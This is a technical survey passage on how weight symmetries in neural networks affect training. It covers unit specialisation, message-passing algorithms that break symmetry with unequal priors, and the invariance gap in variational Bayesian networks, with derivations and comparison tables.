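In a narrow sigmoid network, this squared term acted on the shared overlap $R^*$ and so produced exponential growth. In a wide network, the shared overlap is of order $1/M$, well below the random overlaps of order $1/\sqrt M$, and the power law applies to the random overlaps themselves. An overlap that starts at a small value $\omega_0$ takes a time proportional to $1/\omega_0^{\,q-2}$ to grow away from it. For tanh units, halving $\omega_0$ doubles this waiting time, while under exponential growth it would only add a constant.

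Each unit begins its escape from its largest chance overlap, which is of order $\sqrt{\ln M/M}$. At a fixed learning rate, the number of examples before specialisation is therefore of order

$$\frac{M^{1+q/2}}{\eta\,(\ln M)^{(q-2)/2}}.$$

For ReLU units, the estimated number of examples needed is $M^3/\ln M$. The network has of order $M^2$ weights, so the number of examples needed per weight grows with the width, whereas at equilibrium a fixed number per weight was enough. Gradient noise can require a lower learning rate as the network grows, which raises the estimate to $M^q/(\ln M)^{q-2}$.

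Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction in networks with up to 560 units and 560 inputs, at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. For $q$ from 3 to 6, the onset of specialisation followed the faster law. They attribute this to "quadratic shielding", in which a student that already matches the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher has less noise in its gradients. They estimate that shielding speeds up specialisation by a constant factor that depends on the activation function, so the slower law may still apply to networks much larger than those they simulated.

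### Symmetry breaking as an explanation of stepwise learning

Training curves of real networks often show plateaus followed by sudden drops. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that weight symmetries are the main cause. In their view, learning moves from one symmetry group to another. A network leaves a plateau when it breaks a symmetry, for example when two identical units separate, and weight decay or gradient noise can later restore the symmetry. Each change alters the number of effectively free weights, and so the complexity of the functions the network can represent.

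Their direct evidence on timing comes from small networks. In one test they trained a student on a teacher's outputs, starting from weights so small that the average distance between units was about $10^{-4}$. They counted a symmetry as broken when the distance between a pair of units exceeded a threshold, set between 0.05 and 0.2. These crossings coincided well with the sudden drops in the loss.

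The escape calculation predicts this coincidence, which is nearly unavoidable for such a start. While two units are almost identical, they compute little more than one unit could, so the loss cannot fall much further until they separate. The test therefore provides little evidence about networks that start with ordinary random weights, whose units are far apart from the beginning. Ziyin and colleagues write only that the jumps between symmetric states are potentially the cause of the plateaus.

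The wide networks of Zhou and colleagues are a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, at least for permutation symmetry. Their student units start as independent Gaussian vectors, far from identical, and the loss still falls in steps. With ReLU units, the first two drops occur when the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target, before any of its units has aligned with a particular teacher unit, and only the last drop comes from specialisation.

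## Training by message passing: the symmetric fixed point and the unequal starting prior

Gradient training usually starts from random weights, so hidden units differ from the first step, even if they specialise slowly. Message passing starts from a belief about each weight, and a homogeneous prior makes these beliefs the same for every unit. Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation*, reported that this hinders learning. They attribute this to a "strongly attractive symmetric fixed point" caused by the permutation symmetry, and they avoid it by giving every weight a different prior at the start. In the networks they mostly trained, permutation symmetry is only part of the problem.

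### Factor graphs and belief propagation

A factor graph is a diagram of a probability distribution written as a product of simpler functions, called factors. It has one node for each variable and one for each factor, and an edge joins each factor to the variables it depends on. In the factor graph of a neural network, the variables are the weights and the activations of the hidden units on each training example. Each weight has a factor for its prior, and each unit has one factor per example that ties its activation to its weights and inputs. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 501 units and ten outputs has about 650,000 weights, and a batch of 128 examples adds about 128,000 hidden activations.

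Belief propagation estimates the distribution of each variable by sending messages along the edges. A factor $f$ and a variable $x$ exchange the messages

$$\nu_{f\to x}(x)=\sum_{x'\neq x} f(x,x',\dots)\prod_{x'\neq x}\nu_{x'\to f}(x'),\qquad \nu_{x\to f}(x)=\prod_{f'\neq f}\nu_{f'\to x}(x),$$

where the sum runs over all values of the factor's other variables. Each message leaves out whatever came along the same edge in the opposite direction, so the algorithm does not count evidence twice. The product of all messages arriving at a variable gives its distribution. This is exact if the graph is a tree. The graph of a neural network is full of loops, because every weight takes part in the factors of every example, so the result is approximate and the messages may not settle.

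A very small network shows what can go wrong even when belief propagation is exact. It has one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden unit with a sign activation. The incoming weight $w$ and the outgoing weight $v$ are each 1 or −1, so the output is $vw$. If the correct output is 1, the weights must be equal. The factor's message to $w$ is the probability that $v$ equals $w$. When the prior gives 1 and −1 equal probability, this is one half for either value of $w$, so the belief about $w$ does not change. The belief about $v$ does not change either, for the same reason. The learner can infer from this training example only that the two weights are equal, which separate beliefs about $v$ and $w$ cannot express.

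With an unequal prior that gives $v=1$ probability 0.6, the message to $w$ favours 1 by 0.6 to 0.4, and the mean of $w$ moves from 0 to 0.2.

### The posterior-as-prior rule

Most of Lucibello and colleagues' networks have weights of 1 or −1 and sign activations. The belief about the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is then a single number $\theta_{ji}$, with $q(W_{ji})\propto e^{\theta_{ji}W_{ji}}$, and the mean of the weight is $\tanh\theta_{ji}$. The training data arrive in small batches. For each batch $t$, message passing approximates the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next batch:

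$$q_{t+1}(W)\approx\big[P(W\mid \text{batch }t,\,q_t)\big]^{\rho},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\rho\,(\theta_t+H_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the evidence from the batch about the weight. The exponent $\rho$ is close to 1 and controls how fast old evidence fades. It needs tuning, like a learning rate. With $\rho=1$, batches of one example, and a single pass through the data, the rule reduces to assumed density filtering, an older method that updates a simplified posterior one observation at a time.

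Within a batch, a forward pass computes the units' activations and a backward pass carries evidence from the labels to the weights. Lucibello and colleagues assume that the weighted sum entering each unit is Gaussian, which is reasonable when many independent terms contribute to it. Each message then needs only a mean and a variance. For unit $j$ and example $\mu$, the forward equations are

$$m_{ji}=\tanh(\theta_{ji}+H_{ji}),\qquad \omega_{j\mu}=\sum_i m_{ji}\,\hat x_{i\mu},\qquad \hat x_{j\mu}=\tanh\!\Big(B_{j\mu}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\Phi(\omega_{j\mu}/\sqrt{V_{j\mu}})}{\Phi(-\omega_{j\mu}/\sqrt{V_{j\mu}})}\Big).$$

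The mean of the weight is $m_{ji}$. The weighted sum has mean $\omega_{j\mu}$ and variance $V_{j\mu}$, the mean activation is $\hat x_{j\mu}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. $B_{j\mu}$ is the evidence about the activation that comes from the layer above. The backward equations are

$$g_{j\mu}=\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega_{j\mu}}\ln\!\Big[e^{B_{j\mu}}\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\omega_{j\mu}}{\sqrt{V_{j\mu}}}\Big)+e^{-B_{j\mu}}\Phi\Big(-\tfrac{\omega_{j\mu}}{\sqrt{V_{j\mu}}}\Big)\Big],\qquad B_{i\mu}=\sum_j m_{ji}\,g_{j\mu},\qquad H_{ji}=\sum_\mu \hat x_{i\mu}\,g_{j\mu}.$$

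The full equations also subtract each message's own contribution from these sums. The backward signal $g_{j\mu}$ measures how much better the evidence would fit if the unit's weighted sum were slightly larger. For an output unit, the label $y_\mu=\pm1$ replaces $B$, and the signal is $y_\mu\sqrt{2/(\pi V)}$ when $\omega=0$. As in ordinary backpropagation, each layer receives the signals of the layer above through the connecting weights and multiplies them by its own inputs.

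Lucibello and colleagues reset $B$ and $H$ to zero at the start of each batch. In their experiments, they then make one forward pass and one backward pass, because more iterations rarely improved the results.

### What a homogeneous prior does

Suppose every $\theta$ is zero, so each weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. All the weight means are then zero, and so are the means $\omega$ of the weighted sums. A sign unit whose weighted sum is symmetric around zero is equally likely to output 1 or −1, so every hidden activation has mean zero.

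In the backward pass, the output unit produces a nonzero signal because it receives the label. But the evidence $B$ that reaches the last hidden layer is this signal multiplied by the weight means, which are zero. With $B=0$, the expression inside the logarithm is $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$ for every $\omega$, so the backward signal $g$ is zero for every hidden unit in that layer, and therefore in every layer below.

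Every $H$ is therefore zero, because the weights into the output unit have a nonzero backward signal but inputs with mean zero, and the weights below have no backward signal. No belief changes, whatever the data and however many batches follow. With Gaussian weights and a two-class output, the terms that would change the variances cancel too, so the posterior after each batch equals the prior. Lucibello and colleagues also used simplified versions of belief propagation, including AMP, which add only terms that are zero in this state.

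A network without hidden layers avoids this problem. Its inputs are known numbers, so $H_{i}=\sum_\mu x_{i\mu}g_\mu$ is usually nonzero and learning starts with the first batch.

The zero state comes from the sign-flip symmetry, which sign units share with tanh units. Under this symmetry, the label gives no evidence about the sign of any single weight. The zero state does not depend on having interchangeable units, because the network with a single hidden unit was stuck in the same way. Permutation symmetry has a separate effect, which appears once the sign-flip symmetry is gone. If we fix all the outgoing weights at 1, as in a committee machine, the label does give evidence about the activations, and the incoming weights start to move. But $B_{j\mu}$ is the same for every hidden unit, so $g_{j\mu}$ and $H_{ji}$ are as well, and the units all learn the same feature. The same happens if all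 the weights start with a common nonzero mean, as the invariance proof implies.

ReLU units have no sign-flip symmetry, so they leave the zero state. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum has mean 0 and variance $V$ has a positive mean activation, $\sqrt{V/2\pi}$. In a two-class network with one hidden layer, the outgoing weights therefore move on the first batch, and the incoming weights follow once the outgoing means are no longer zero. All the hidden units receive the same update at every step, so they do not specialise.

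### The unequal starting prior

To break the symmetry, Lucibello and colleagues draw each weight's parameter at random before the first batch:

$$\theta_{ji}=\varepsilon z_{ji},\qquad z_{ji}\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The starting mean of the weight is then $\tanh(\varepsilon z_{ji})$. This prior is inhomogeneous because each weight has its own parameter. The draw happens only once, and the posterior-as-prior rule then carries it forward. They write that "a little initial heterogeneity" was enough to keep the units specialised at all later steps.

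The main comparison is with BinaryNet, a gradient method for the same kind of network. BinaryNet keeps a continuous copy of each weight, computes gradients with the copies rounded to 1 or −1, and applies the updates to the unrounded copies. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 501 units for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), without biases or batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations). The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified, averaged over five random starts, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes.

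| Data set | BinaryNet | Belief propagation | AMP | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 60.4 |

Message passing was thus about as accurate as gradient training in 2021 for fully connected networks with binary weights. The CIFAR-10 errors are high because fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs; convolutional networks of the time had errors of only a few per cent. On the CIFAR-10 training images, belief propagation reached an error of 4.7%, against 13.0% for BinaryNet. Averaging predictions over the approximate posterior also gave lower test errors than a single setting of the weights, so the stored beliefs contained useful information about uncertainty.

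These errors show that the hidden units had become different. If all the sign units in the first hidden layer computed the same feature, up to a change of sign, the layer would have only two possible states. The network could give at most two answers, so it would misclassify at least 80% of the images in a balanced ten-class test.

Lucibello and colleagues also measured how similar the units were. During successful training, the weights of each unit became nearly certain, while the average overlap between units in a hidden layer stayed far below 1. This is weaker evidence than the test errors, because untrained units with random weights already have low overlaps. The average is also signed, so overlaps of 1 and −1 can cancel, although two sign units can be redundant in either case.

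In another experiment, Lucibello and colleagues used a fixed random mask to set up to 90% of the weights to zero. On these masked networks, belief propagation and the mean-field version did better than BinaryNet, while AMP did worse. The mask connects the hidden units to different inputs, so it breaks the permutation symmetry even if the prior does not. The sign-flip symmetry remains, so the network would still need nonzero starting means.

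### How much inequality is enough

Lucibello and colleagues do not directly test the claim that a little heterogeneity suffices. They plot the distribution of starting means for several values of $\varepsilon$, but their reported experiments use $\varepsilon=1$, with no comparison of test errors across values and no run with a homogeneous prior. They support the claim only with a general remark that performance is robust within a reasonable range of the method's settings, and $\varepsilon$ is one of those settings.

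Setting $\varepsilon=1$ makes the prior substantially heterogeneous. The median absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is 0.67, and $\tanh 0.67$ is 0.59, so half of the weights start with a mean above 0.59 in absolute value. The prior gives one of the two possible values of each of these weights a probability of at least 79%. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this figure would be 50.3%.

The starting draw also lasts. Unrolling the posterior-as-prior rule over $T$ batches gives

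$$\theta_T=\rho^T\theta_0+\sum_{t<T}\rho^{T-t}H_t.$$

The two lower layers of weights had $\rho=1.0001$ for the three data sets in the table. A hundred epochs on MNIST take about 46,900 batches, so the factor in front of $\theta_0$ grows to about 109, which is more than the weight of any later batch. In the last layer, where $\rho=0.9$, the factor falls below 1% after 44 batches. The random start of the lower layers therefore remains a permanent part of what they learn.

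It may seem contradictory that the symmetric fixed point is strongly attractive and yet easy to leave. The equations allow both, because the algorithm has two loops. Take one hidden layer of $M$ sign units, one output and $d$ inputs of 1 or −1, and let all the weight means be small. Write $\bar w_j$ and $\bar v_j$ for the mean incoming and outgoing weights of unit $j$. To first order, and without the corrections for a message's own contribution, the evidence from a batch is

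$$H^{\text{in}}_j=c\,\bar v_j\,S,\qquad H^{\text{out}}_j=c\,S\cdot\bar w_j,\qquad S=\sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu,\qquad c=\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{dM}}.$$

The vector $S$ is the sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by its label. The largest factor by which these equations can multiply a deviation is $\kappa=c\lVert S\rVert$. If a batch has $n$ examples and every input component has a correlation of size $r$ with the label, then $\kappa=2nr/(\pi\sqrt M)$. For $n=128$, $r=0.1$ and $M=501$, $\kappa$ is 0.36.

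When the prior is homogeneous and message passing iterates many times on one batch, each iteration replaces the means with the new evidence. A small deviation in the messages then shrinks to at most 36% of its size per iteration, and to less than 1% after five, so the symmetric state is strongly attractive within a batch. Across batches, the posterior-as-prior rule adds the new evidence to the old parameters. With $\rho=1$ and one iteration per batch, a deviation in the priors can grow by 36% per batch, or a hundredfold in 15 batches. An epoch on MNIST has 469 batches, so even a tiny difference in the starting prior would move the network out of the zero state early in training.

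Units can leave the zero state without specialising. In the direction that grows, each unit's incoming weights are a multiple of $S$, and its outgoing weight has the same sign as that multiple. Two units with opposite signs therefore make the same contribution to the output, and the whole layer computes one feature, the sign of $S\cdot x$. This resembles the plateau in gradient training, where all the units first learn a shared direction. To first order, the growth does not affect the components of the incoming weights orthogonal to $S$. At $\varepsilon=1$, these components are large and differ from unit to unit. At a very small $\varepsilon$, they would be tiny when the shared feature came to dominate, so the units would have to separate from near-identical states.

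This calculation assumes one output and equally informative inputs, so the numbers are only a guide for ten-class images. But it does show that runs with $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 1 are missing. Recording both the test error and the overlaps in these runs would show how much inequality the units need to specialise. A run with $\varepsilon=0$ would be uninformative because the equations already determine its outcome.

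### Expectation and probabilistic backpropagation

Earlier algorithms of this kind face the same problem at the start. Soudry and Meir (2013), in *Mean Field Bayes Backpropagation*, train networks of sign units with binary weights, where each hidden unit has a single outgoing connection. Their algorithm updates a factorised approximation after every example and treats the input to each unit as Gaussian. For each weight, it stores the log odds of 1 against −1, and each example adds a term $R$ to this value.

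In layers above the first, $R$ is proportional to the mean activation of the unit below. In the first layer, it is proportional to a backward quantity that contains the mean weights of the layers above. If all the weight means are zero, both quantities are zero and every $R$ vanishes, as in Lucibello and colleagues' equations. Soudry and Meir call their algorithm parameter-free except for its initial conditions, but their equations rule out the natural neutral choice of even odds for every weight.

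In 2014, Soudry, Hubara and Meir extended the approach to continuous as well as discrete weights, under the name expectation backpropagation. *Training Binary Multilayer Neural Networks for Image Classification using Expectation Backpropagation* (2015) describes its two main approximations, again a factorised posterior and Gaussian inputs to each layer. The zero state does not depend on the details of either approximation. In a network of sign units with hidden layers and no biases, an example's label is independent of any single weight as long as every other weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Expectation backpropagation with such units must therefore also start from unequal means. Lucibello and colleagues ran it for comparison and remarked that its success has no clear explanation, since the weights of a multilayer network are certainly not independent.

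Probabilistic backpropagation works with continuous weights and ReLU units. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, store a mean $m$ and a variance $s$ for every weight. For each example they compute $Z$, the probability that the current beliefs give to the correct output, and update the mean by

$$m\to m+s\,\frac{\partial\ln Z}{\partial m}.$$

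The prior is an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero and an uncertain precision (the inverse of the variance). The algorithm first sets every mean to 0 and every variance to infinity, then incorporates the prior. This update leaves every mean at 0 and sets every variance to 1.2, so the state is fully symmetric when the first example arrives.

The first example shifts the means of all the outgoing weights by the same amount in the direction of the target, because hidden ReLU units have positive mean activations. It also shifts the means of the incoming weights, even though the outgoing means are still zero, because the incoming weights affect the variance of the output and $Z$ depends on that variance. Every unit in a layer receives the same shifts, so these steps alone would keep the units identical through the whole data set. An implementation therefore has to perturb the means before it processes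 the examples. Hernández-Lobato and Adams found predictions competitive with other methods on ten real-world data sets, which would be hard to achieve if each layer acted as a single unit.

### Random prior means for another reason

In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) start from unequal beliefs but do not present this as a remedy for symmetry. They approximate each message from a factor directly. Older methods first approximate the belief about a variable and then divide out the incoming message, which can produce invalid messages with a negative variance. The networks in the paper have Gaussian weights and leaky ReLU units, which pass on a fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

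Each weight has a Gaussian prior whose mean is drawn at random with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the unit's number of inputs. In the main experiment, the prior variance around this mean is only $1/(3d)$, so three quarters of the weights' total variance comes from the random means. Herbrich and colleagues justify the scale by He initialization, a standard rule for initial weights that keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer, and do not mention permutation symmetry.

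The random means nevertheless serve the purpose that Lucibello and colleagues give for them. The algorithm passes evidence back to a hidden activation $x$ through the message for $x$ from a product $z=wx$. When the mean of $w$ is zero, their formula gives this message a precision of zero, so it carries no information. With a zero-mean prior, the layers below the output weights would therefore learn nothing at first. The output weights would still move, because the leaky ReLU units have nonzero mean activations, and signals would then reach the lower layers. But the units of a layer would receive identical messages throughout.

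In their main test, Herbrich and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of six and five units on 200 points from a function of one variable, and repeated this over 20 data sets. Outside the range of the training data, DMA predicted better than the gradient methods Adam and AdamW, with a median negative log-likelihood of 0.80 against 4.05 for the best gradient run (lower is better). No run used equal prior means, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the random means.

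The weights of the true network came from the same kind of prior, but it is unclear from the description of the test whether the learner's prior had the same random means. If it did, the prior would already indicate which unit should learn which feature, like the labelled side information that Aubin and colleagues needed in their proof for the committee machine, but far stronger.

### Fixing a source node

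Belief propagation can also fail on symmetric problems outside neural networks. *Belief propagation for finite networks using a symmetry-breaking source node* (Kim and Kirkley, 2025) proposes a remedy other than an unequal starting prior. The paper studies the Ising model, in which each node of a network has a spin of 1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to agree. Reversing all the spins leaves the probability unchanged, so each spin averages exactly zero. At low temperatures, however, almost all the spins in a typical sample agree, and researchers usually want to know how strongly.

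On a tree, belief propagation returns the exact answer, zero, which is useless for this purpose. The posterior mean of interchangeable hidden units has the same problem. Kim and Kirkley fix one well-connected node, the source, at 1 and run belief propagation as usual on the others. The averages then measure agreement with the source. Kim and Kirkley also apply this idea to percolation, a model of random connections where the goal is to find the size of the largest connected cluster.

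Across 139 real-world networks, the method gave consistently smaller errors than ordinary belief propagation with the same amount of computation. The gain was largest in networks with few loops. Both methods remained inaccurate in lattices and other networks with many short loops.

Their tests also show when an unequal start is enough. On a tree with two or more extra edges, ordinary belief propagation has a threshold in connection strength. Above it, the symmetric solution is unstable, and unequal initial messages lead to another solution. Below it, only the symmetric solution exists, so the messages converge to it from any start. A source node works above and below the threshold because it stays fixed throughout the iterations. In Lucibello and colleagues' algorithm, the prior is likewise fixed during message passing within a batch, but the data can change it between batches.

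Kim and Kirkley mention deep learning only as a possible extension. Transferring the method would take more than one fixed value, because the Ising model has a single symmetry operation, the reversal of all spins, while a layer of $M$ sign units has $2^M M!$ of them. Fixing one outgoing weight of each unit at 1 would remove the sign flips but leave the units interchangeable. Separating the units would also require fixing incoming weights in a different pattern for each unit, and each fixed weight would be only one of hundreds in its unit's sum.

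## Experiments in Bayesian neural networks: what interchangeable units do to approximate posteriors

Message passing updates an approximate posterior by fixed rules. Variational inference, the standard way to train large Bayesian neural networks, instead improves the approximate posterior by gradient descent on an explicit objective. Like message passing, it usually stores a separate mean and variance for each weight, so it cannot represent the dependence between interchangeable units. Because the objective is explicit, we can calculate how much this limitation worsens its value.

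### Fitting a simple distribution to the posterior

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions $q$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\theta\mid D)\big],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The posterior contains the unknown constant $p(D)$, but Bayes' rule separates it out:

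$$\ln p(D)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

Computing the right-hand side, called the evidence lower bound, requires only the likelihood and the prior. The first term measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Maximising the bound minimises the divergence of $q$ from the posterior. $q$ is usually a factorised Gaussian.

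The divergence averages over $q$ rather than the posterior, so it penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for missing part of the posterior. One would therefore expect $q$ to concentrate on one of the $M!$ relabelled copies of a good network. This would not harm predictions, since every copy computes the same function.

### The cost of choosing one copy

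Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over all relabellings:

$$\bar q(\theta)=\frac1{M!}\sum_\pi q(\pi\theta).$$

Under a homogeneous prior the posterior is exchangeable, so relabelling changes neither $\ln p(\theta\mid D)$ nor $\ln\bar q(\theta)$. Both therefore have the same average under $q$ as under $\bar q$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln\bar q(\theta)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q).$$

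If $q$ sits on one copy and the copies do not overlap, only one term of the sum contributes wherever $q$ has its probability. There $\bar q=q/M!$, so the difference is $\ln M!$, which is 0.69 nats for two units and 148 nats for 50.

In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) call this difference the invariance gap and prove that $q$ and its averaged version $\bar q$ make the same predictions. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) show that the gap equals the mutual information between the relabelling and the weights, which is how much a draw from $\bar q$ reveals about which copy of $q$ it came from. The gap is at most $\ln M!$, and it is zero when relabelling the units leaves $q$ unchanged.

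Between these extremes, the gap grows with the distance between the copies. For two units whose approximate posteriors are Gaussian with equal variances, it is 0.11 nats when the mean of $q$ lies one standard deviation from its swapped version, and 0.63 nats at four standard deviations. The objective therefore contains a term that favours similar approximate posteriors for different units.

The $\ln M!$ gap does not affect the choice between two fits that both have well-separated copies, because it is the same for each. It matters only when a fit with distinct units is compared with one whose units are similar. The penalty on the fit with distinct units is then about $\ln M-1$ nats per unit, or about 3 nats per unit when $M=50$, regardless of the number of examples. Because the likelihood gain from distinct units grows with the number of examples, the penalty matters most when there is little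 data per unit.

### Fits that settle between copies

Gelberg and colleagues tested whether a fit settles on one copy. They approximated a mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 1, by a single Gaussian that started exactly on one of them. When the centres were more than about five standard deviations apart, the fit stayed near its starting point. When they were closer, the best single Gaussian lay halfway between them and was wider than either.

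For a neural network the halfway point can be useless. Gelberg and colleagues used a network with two ReLU units and two adjustable weights,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x),$$

trained on 100 points of the function $a|x|$. The solutions are $(a,-a)$ and $(-a,a)$, and halfway between them is $(0,0)$, where the network outputs zero for every input. The factorised fit did settle between the two solutions. For $a=0.2$ its mean squared test error was 0.18, against 0.12 for a fit that accounted for the swap. The standard deviation across runs was 0.16 to 0.19, so the plotted posteriors are better evidence than the errors.

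Gelberg and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, the distance from any weight setting to its nearest relabelled copy becomes small relative to the length of the weight vector as the layer widens. A short averaging argument gives a stronger bound. The squared distance between two units' weights, averaged over all pairs, is at most $2\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(M-1)$, so swapping the closest pair moves the weights by at most $2\lVert\theta\rVert/\sqrt{M-1}$.

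Whether a fit settles between two copies depends on how many standard deviations apart they are, not on their distance relative to the length of the whole weight vector, which grows with the number of units. Swapping two units with 784 inputs and weights drawn independently from the prior moves the weights by about 56 prior standard deviations, whatever the width of the layer. Units this far apart will not merge, so the theorem does not show that interpolation is a problem in wide networks. Units can merge if their weights are few, small or poorly determined by the data.

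### Units that stay at their prior

A factorised fit can also reduce the divergence by leaving units at the prior. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh units to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 examples and 13 inputs. In the fitted distribution, 39 units had outgoing weights that were almost certainly zero and incoming weights that exactly followed the prior, so only the other 11 contributed to the output.

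Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-unit network and started the fit at the true weights with small variances. Many units still dropped out during training, so poor optimisation was not the cause. Fewer dropped out with more data. With five, 25 or 100 examples, the sampled functions consisted of a few steps, one for each remaining tanh unit. A correct posterior would have been very uncertain about most outgoing weights, rather than confident that they were zero.

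An outgoing weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.1 nats from a standard Gaussian prior. Once that weight is zero, the incoming weights have no effect on the fit and can return to the prior, where their KL divergence is zero. If the data instead constrained the 13 incoming weights and the bias to a standard deviation of 0.1 each, their KL divergence would total at least 25 nats. Dropping the unit therefore improves the variational objective unless keeping it improves the fit by more than the difference in KL divergence.

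Permutation symmetry accounts for part of these 25 nats. The 39 unused units all have the same approximate posterior, so the fit has only $50!/39!$ distinct copies instead of $50!$, which reduces the invariance gap from 148 to 42 nats. This saving is already included in the prior term. It is only about 3 nats per unit, so most of the incentive to drop a unit has other causes.

Kurle and colleagues locate a larger source in a continuous symmetry. Their example is a linear model in which the data depend only on the average of $d$ weights,

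$$y=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d w_i+\text{noise},$$

so any change that leaves the sum alone leaves the likelihood alone. The prior variance of each weight is proportional to $d$, which keeps the prior on the average the same for every $d$. With prior variance 1 for the average, noise variance 0.0585 and ten observations, the exact posterior variance of the average is 0.006. The best factorised fit gives 0.055 for 10 weights and 0.85 for 1,000, almost as if there had been no data.

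The invariance gap explains the failure. If the factorised fit used the variances that give the correct posterior after averaging over the symmetry, its gap would be about 2.1 nats for each weight beyond the first. But an optimal fit's KL divergence from the prior cannot exceed its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior, which is at most 171 nats for ten observations with value 1. A fit with those variances therefore cannot be optimal beyond about 80 weights. Permutation symmetry is discrete and adds only about $\ln M$ per unit to the gap, whereas shifting weights in directions that the data do not constrain adds to the gap for every weight. Kurle and colleagues show that the layers of a neural network have such directions at each data point.

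*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that, for odd activation functions such as tanh, the predictions of the best factorised fit approach those of the prior as the hidden layer widens, because the prior term pulls each outgoing weight towards zero. In this limit the layer reaches a symmetric state in which every unit has the same approximate posterior, and randomly varying the starting means would not prevent this. The theorem concerns the optimum for a fixed dataset, so it does not apply to a given network once there is enough data.

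A richer family of distributions does not necessarily help. Trippe and Turner compared three nested families on small regression problems, with 50 tanh units each. The table gives the mean log-likelihood of held-out data (higher is better).

| Data set | Fixed variances | Factorised, learned variances | Full covariance within each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
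| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

The full-covariance family can always match the bound of the smaller families, but it predicted worst on these four problems. With fixed variances, a unit cannot be pruned cleanly because its noisy outgoing weight would still disturb the output, and Trippe and Turner attribute the smoother functions to this. The full-covariance fits also lacked a technique for reducing gradient noise that the others used, so optimisation may explain part of their worse predictions.

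### Correcting the objective

Since $q$ and $\bar q$ make the same predictions, one can train $q$ with the bound for $\bar q$. This adds the invariance gap back to the objective and removes the incentive to make units alike. In the linear model the correction has a closed form, and with it the factorised parameters lead to the exact posterior. Kurle and colleagues had not found an efficient way to compute the correction for layered networks.

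Gelberg and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For each draw from $q$, they use $K-1$ random relabellings instead of all $M!$, and compare the draw's density under $q$ with its density under the relabelled versions of $q$. They tested the method on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 30 units. With ten units and $K=20$, accuracy was 93.22%, the same as for ordinary training. With 20 units it rose from 94.84% to 94.91%, and with 30 from 95.43% to 95.55%. The gain increases with width, as they predicted, but even the largest is only 12 more correct images out of 10,000.

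A limit of the estimator may explain the small gains. Its correction can never exceed $\ln K$, which is 3.0 nats for $K=20$, while the full gap for 30 separated units is 75 nats. More importantly, a random relabelling of 30 units moves nearly all of them. Unless almost the whole layer overlaps with its relabelled copy, the estimate is the constant $\ln K$, so it doesn't affect training. The relabellings that matter exchange two similar units, and random sampling rarely finds them. Gelberg and colleagues propose sampling nearby copies more often, and note that the estimate gets noisier as the network grows.

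### Fixing weights and ordering units

Rochussen's method makes the units different by construction, without changing the objective. It holds selected weights constant and infers the rest. In the light version, the first unit of a layer has a fixed connection to the first unit of the layer below, the second to the second, and so on. The remaining units have fixed connections to the layer above. Each unit then has its own pattern of fixed weights. The heavy version fixes a triangle of weights instead of a diagonal.

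Fixing a weight at zero, which deletes the connection, only weakly distinguishes a unit from the others. If another unit's corresponding free weight is close to zero, the two can still be swapped with almost no effect. Rochussen therefore also fixes weights at $+c$ or $-c$, choosing the sign at random and learning $c$ during training. The test used two hidden layers of 50 units, factorised variational inference and a small regression dataset, Energy Efficiency.

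| Fixed weights | Test error (RMSE) | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.684 |
| Light, zero | 0.119 | 0.671 |
| Heavy, zero | 0.107 | 0.728 |
| Light, ±c | 0.089 | 0.971 |
| Heavy, ±c | 0.076 | 1.027 |
| Random positions, as many as light | 0.093 | 0.909 |
| Random positions, as many as heavy | 0.096 | 0.877 |

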